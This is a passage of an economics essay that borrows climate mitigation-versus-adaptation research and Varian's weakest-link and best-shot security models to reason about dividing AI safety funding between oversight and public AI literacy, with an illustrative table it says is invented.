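Adaptation reduces climate damage more than mitigation does if the discount rate is high (3% a year at first), but less if it is low (0.1%). This remains true when the damage is doubled. The answer therefore depends more on a value judgement about the future than on how bad climate change will be.

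If the worst harms from AI lie further off than today's frauds, a funder dividing money for AI safety has to decide how much to discount future harms. But AI's dangers may arrive within years, and over five years even a 3% annual discount rate reduces the weight of a loss by only about 14%. Disagreement over the discount rate should therefore matter less for AI than disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is.

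The possibility of catastrophe also changes the climate results, because the figures in the table assume that damage grows smoothly with temperature. Bosello and colleagues point out that adaptation doesn't lower the temperature, so it can't prevent irreversible damage that nobody could adapt to. They suggest first deciding how much mitigation is needed as a precaution, then using adaptation to deal with the remaining damage. The equivalent for AI would be to set a minimum budget for oversight of catastrophic risks and apply the marginal rule to the rest. This is simpler than putting a number on every harm, but someone still has to choose the minimum, and the precautionary argument gives no obvious limit on how large it should be.

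They find that climate mitigation has to start immediately because the climate responds slowly, while adaptation can wait until there is more damage to prevent. Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013), in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, similarly conclude that being able to adapt makes climate policy cheaper but doesn't justify postponing mitigation. These results need care when applied to AI, where some adaptation is also slow, including changes to school curricula. The advice to start early on whatever takes longest to work still applies, and for AI that includes both alignment research and teaching lasting habits.

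A model's assumptions can easily determine its result. According to Bosello and colleagues, another model in the same literature favoured adaptation because it assumed that spending $3 trillion on it would prevent about $35 trillion of damage. A model of AI spending that assumed courses were very effective would have the same flaw.

Economists also disagree about whether mitigation and adaptation are substitutes. Bosello and colleagues call them complements because the best policy uses both, yet in their model each reduces the need for the other, and emissions by 2100 are 30% higher when adaptation is available. *Knowledge for a warmer world* (2021) notes that theoretical studies tend to treat them as substitutes, but that some real projects serve both aims. It also notes that adaptation mostly brings local and often private benefits, while mitigation helps everyone. A city therefore has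 a stronger motive to build a sea wall than to cut its emissions. Similarly, a bank has its own reasons to train staff against fraud, but no single bank would pay to test a frontier model. This is an argument for spending public money on the tests.

*Power Couple?* (2026) describes climate economists' fear of "adaptation moral hazard", the idea that people who can adapt will stop trying to cut emissions. It adds that if AI helps people adapt, demand for adaptation leads to more data centres and, unless their electricity is clean, more emissions. Defensive AI could create a similar loop. A tool that finds flaws in hospital software protects hospitals, but building better tools also advances the abilities that attackers want.

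### Weakest links and best performers

The two-harm model assumes that one kind of protection can make up for a lack of the other. Security economists have studied what happens when it can't. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian builds on a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and uses a city's walls to distinguish three cases. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, safety depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best performer, which Varian calls the "best shot".

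The numbers in the table are again invented. The loss starts at 100 and falls exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per unit of spending. In the weakest-link row, only the smaller of the two budgets affects the loss. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) uses the same form to model attackers who enter a network through its least protected computer.

| Safety depends on | All to oversight | 7.7 to oversight, 2.3 to literacy | Half each |
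|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Weakest link | 100 | 63.1 | 36.8 |
| Best performer | 13.5 | 21.4 | 36.8 |

An even split is best when safety depends on the weakest link and worst when it depends on the best performer. When safety depends on total effort, the split makes no difference here because both kinds of spending work equally well. If one kind worked better, it should get all the money. Harm 1 in the earlier model depends on total effort, and a funder who cared only about it would give all 10 units to literacy. Oversight gets money in that model only because Harm 2 exists or because literacy might fail.

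Real harms often combine these cases. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives an example from software: one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, finding flaws depends on the testers' total effort, and a good overall design needs only one excellent architect.

Progress in alignment research depends mostly on the best team, because every developer can use the best published method. A funder should therefore favour the most promising teams rather than divide the money equally, but it needs to back several while it doesn't know which will succeed. The protection provided by consent checks at voice-cloning companies depends more on the company with the weakest checks, so a regulator gains more by bringing that company up to a minimum standard than by improving the best one.

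The value of AI literacy depends partly on whether one person's mistake can harm everyone. A literacy course, like phishing training, does little to protect a hospital that a single click can compromise, but it does more against frauds that rob each victim separately. Varian shows that weakest-link systems, which are only as secure as their least careful member, also become less reliable as more people join them, so a large hospital is harder to protect this way than a small one.

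The cases also call for different liability rules. Varian finds that when safety depends on total effort, it works to make the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost, Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider", pay for every failure. When safety depends on the weakest link, courts need to set a standard of care for each party and hold liable those who fall short.

Varian also considers an attacker who responds to the defence. Each side weighs the cost of its effort against what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower, it needs only enough protection to make the attacker give up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to spend as much as it can, and the attacker keeps trying. Cheap AI lowers the attacker's costs, so a problem that a modest budget would have solved can become one that uses up any budget. A payment hold reduces the attacker's gain,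 because a fraudster who expects banks to stop most transfers expects less money from each call.
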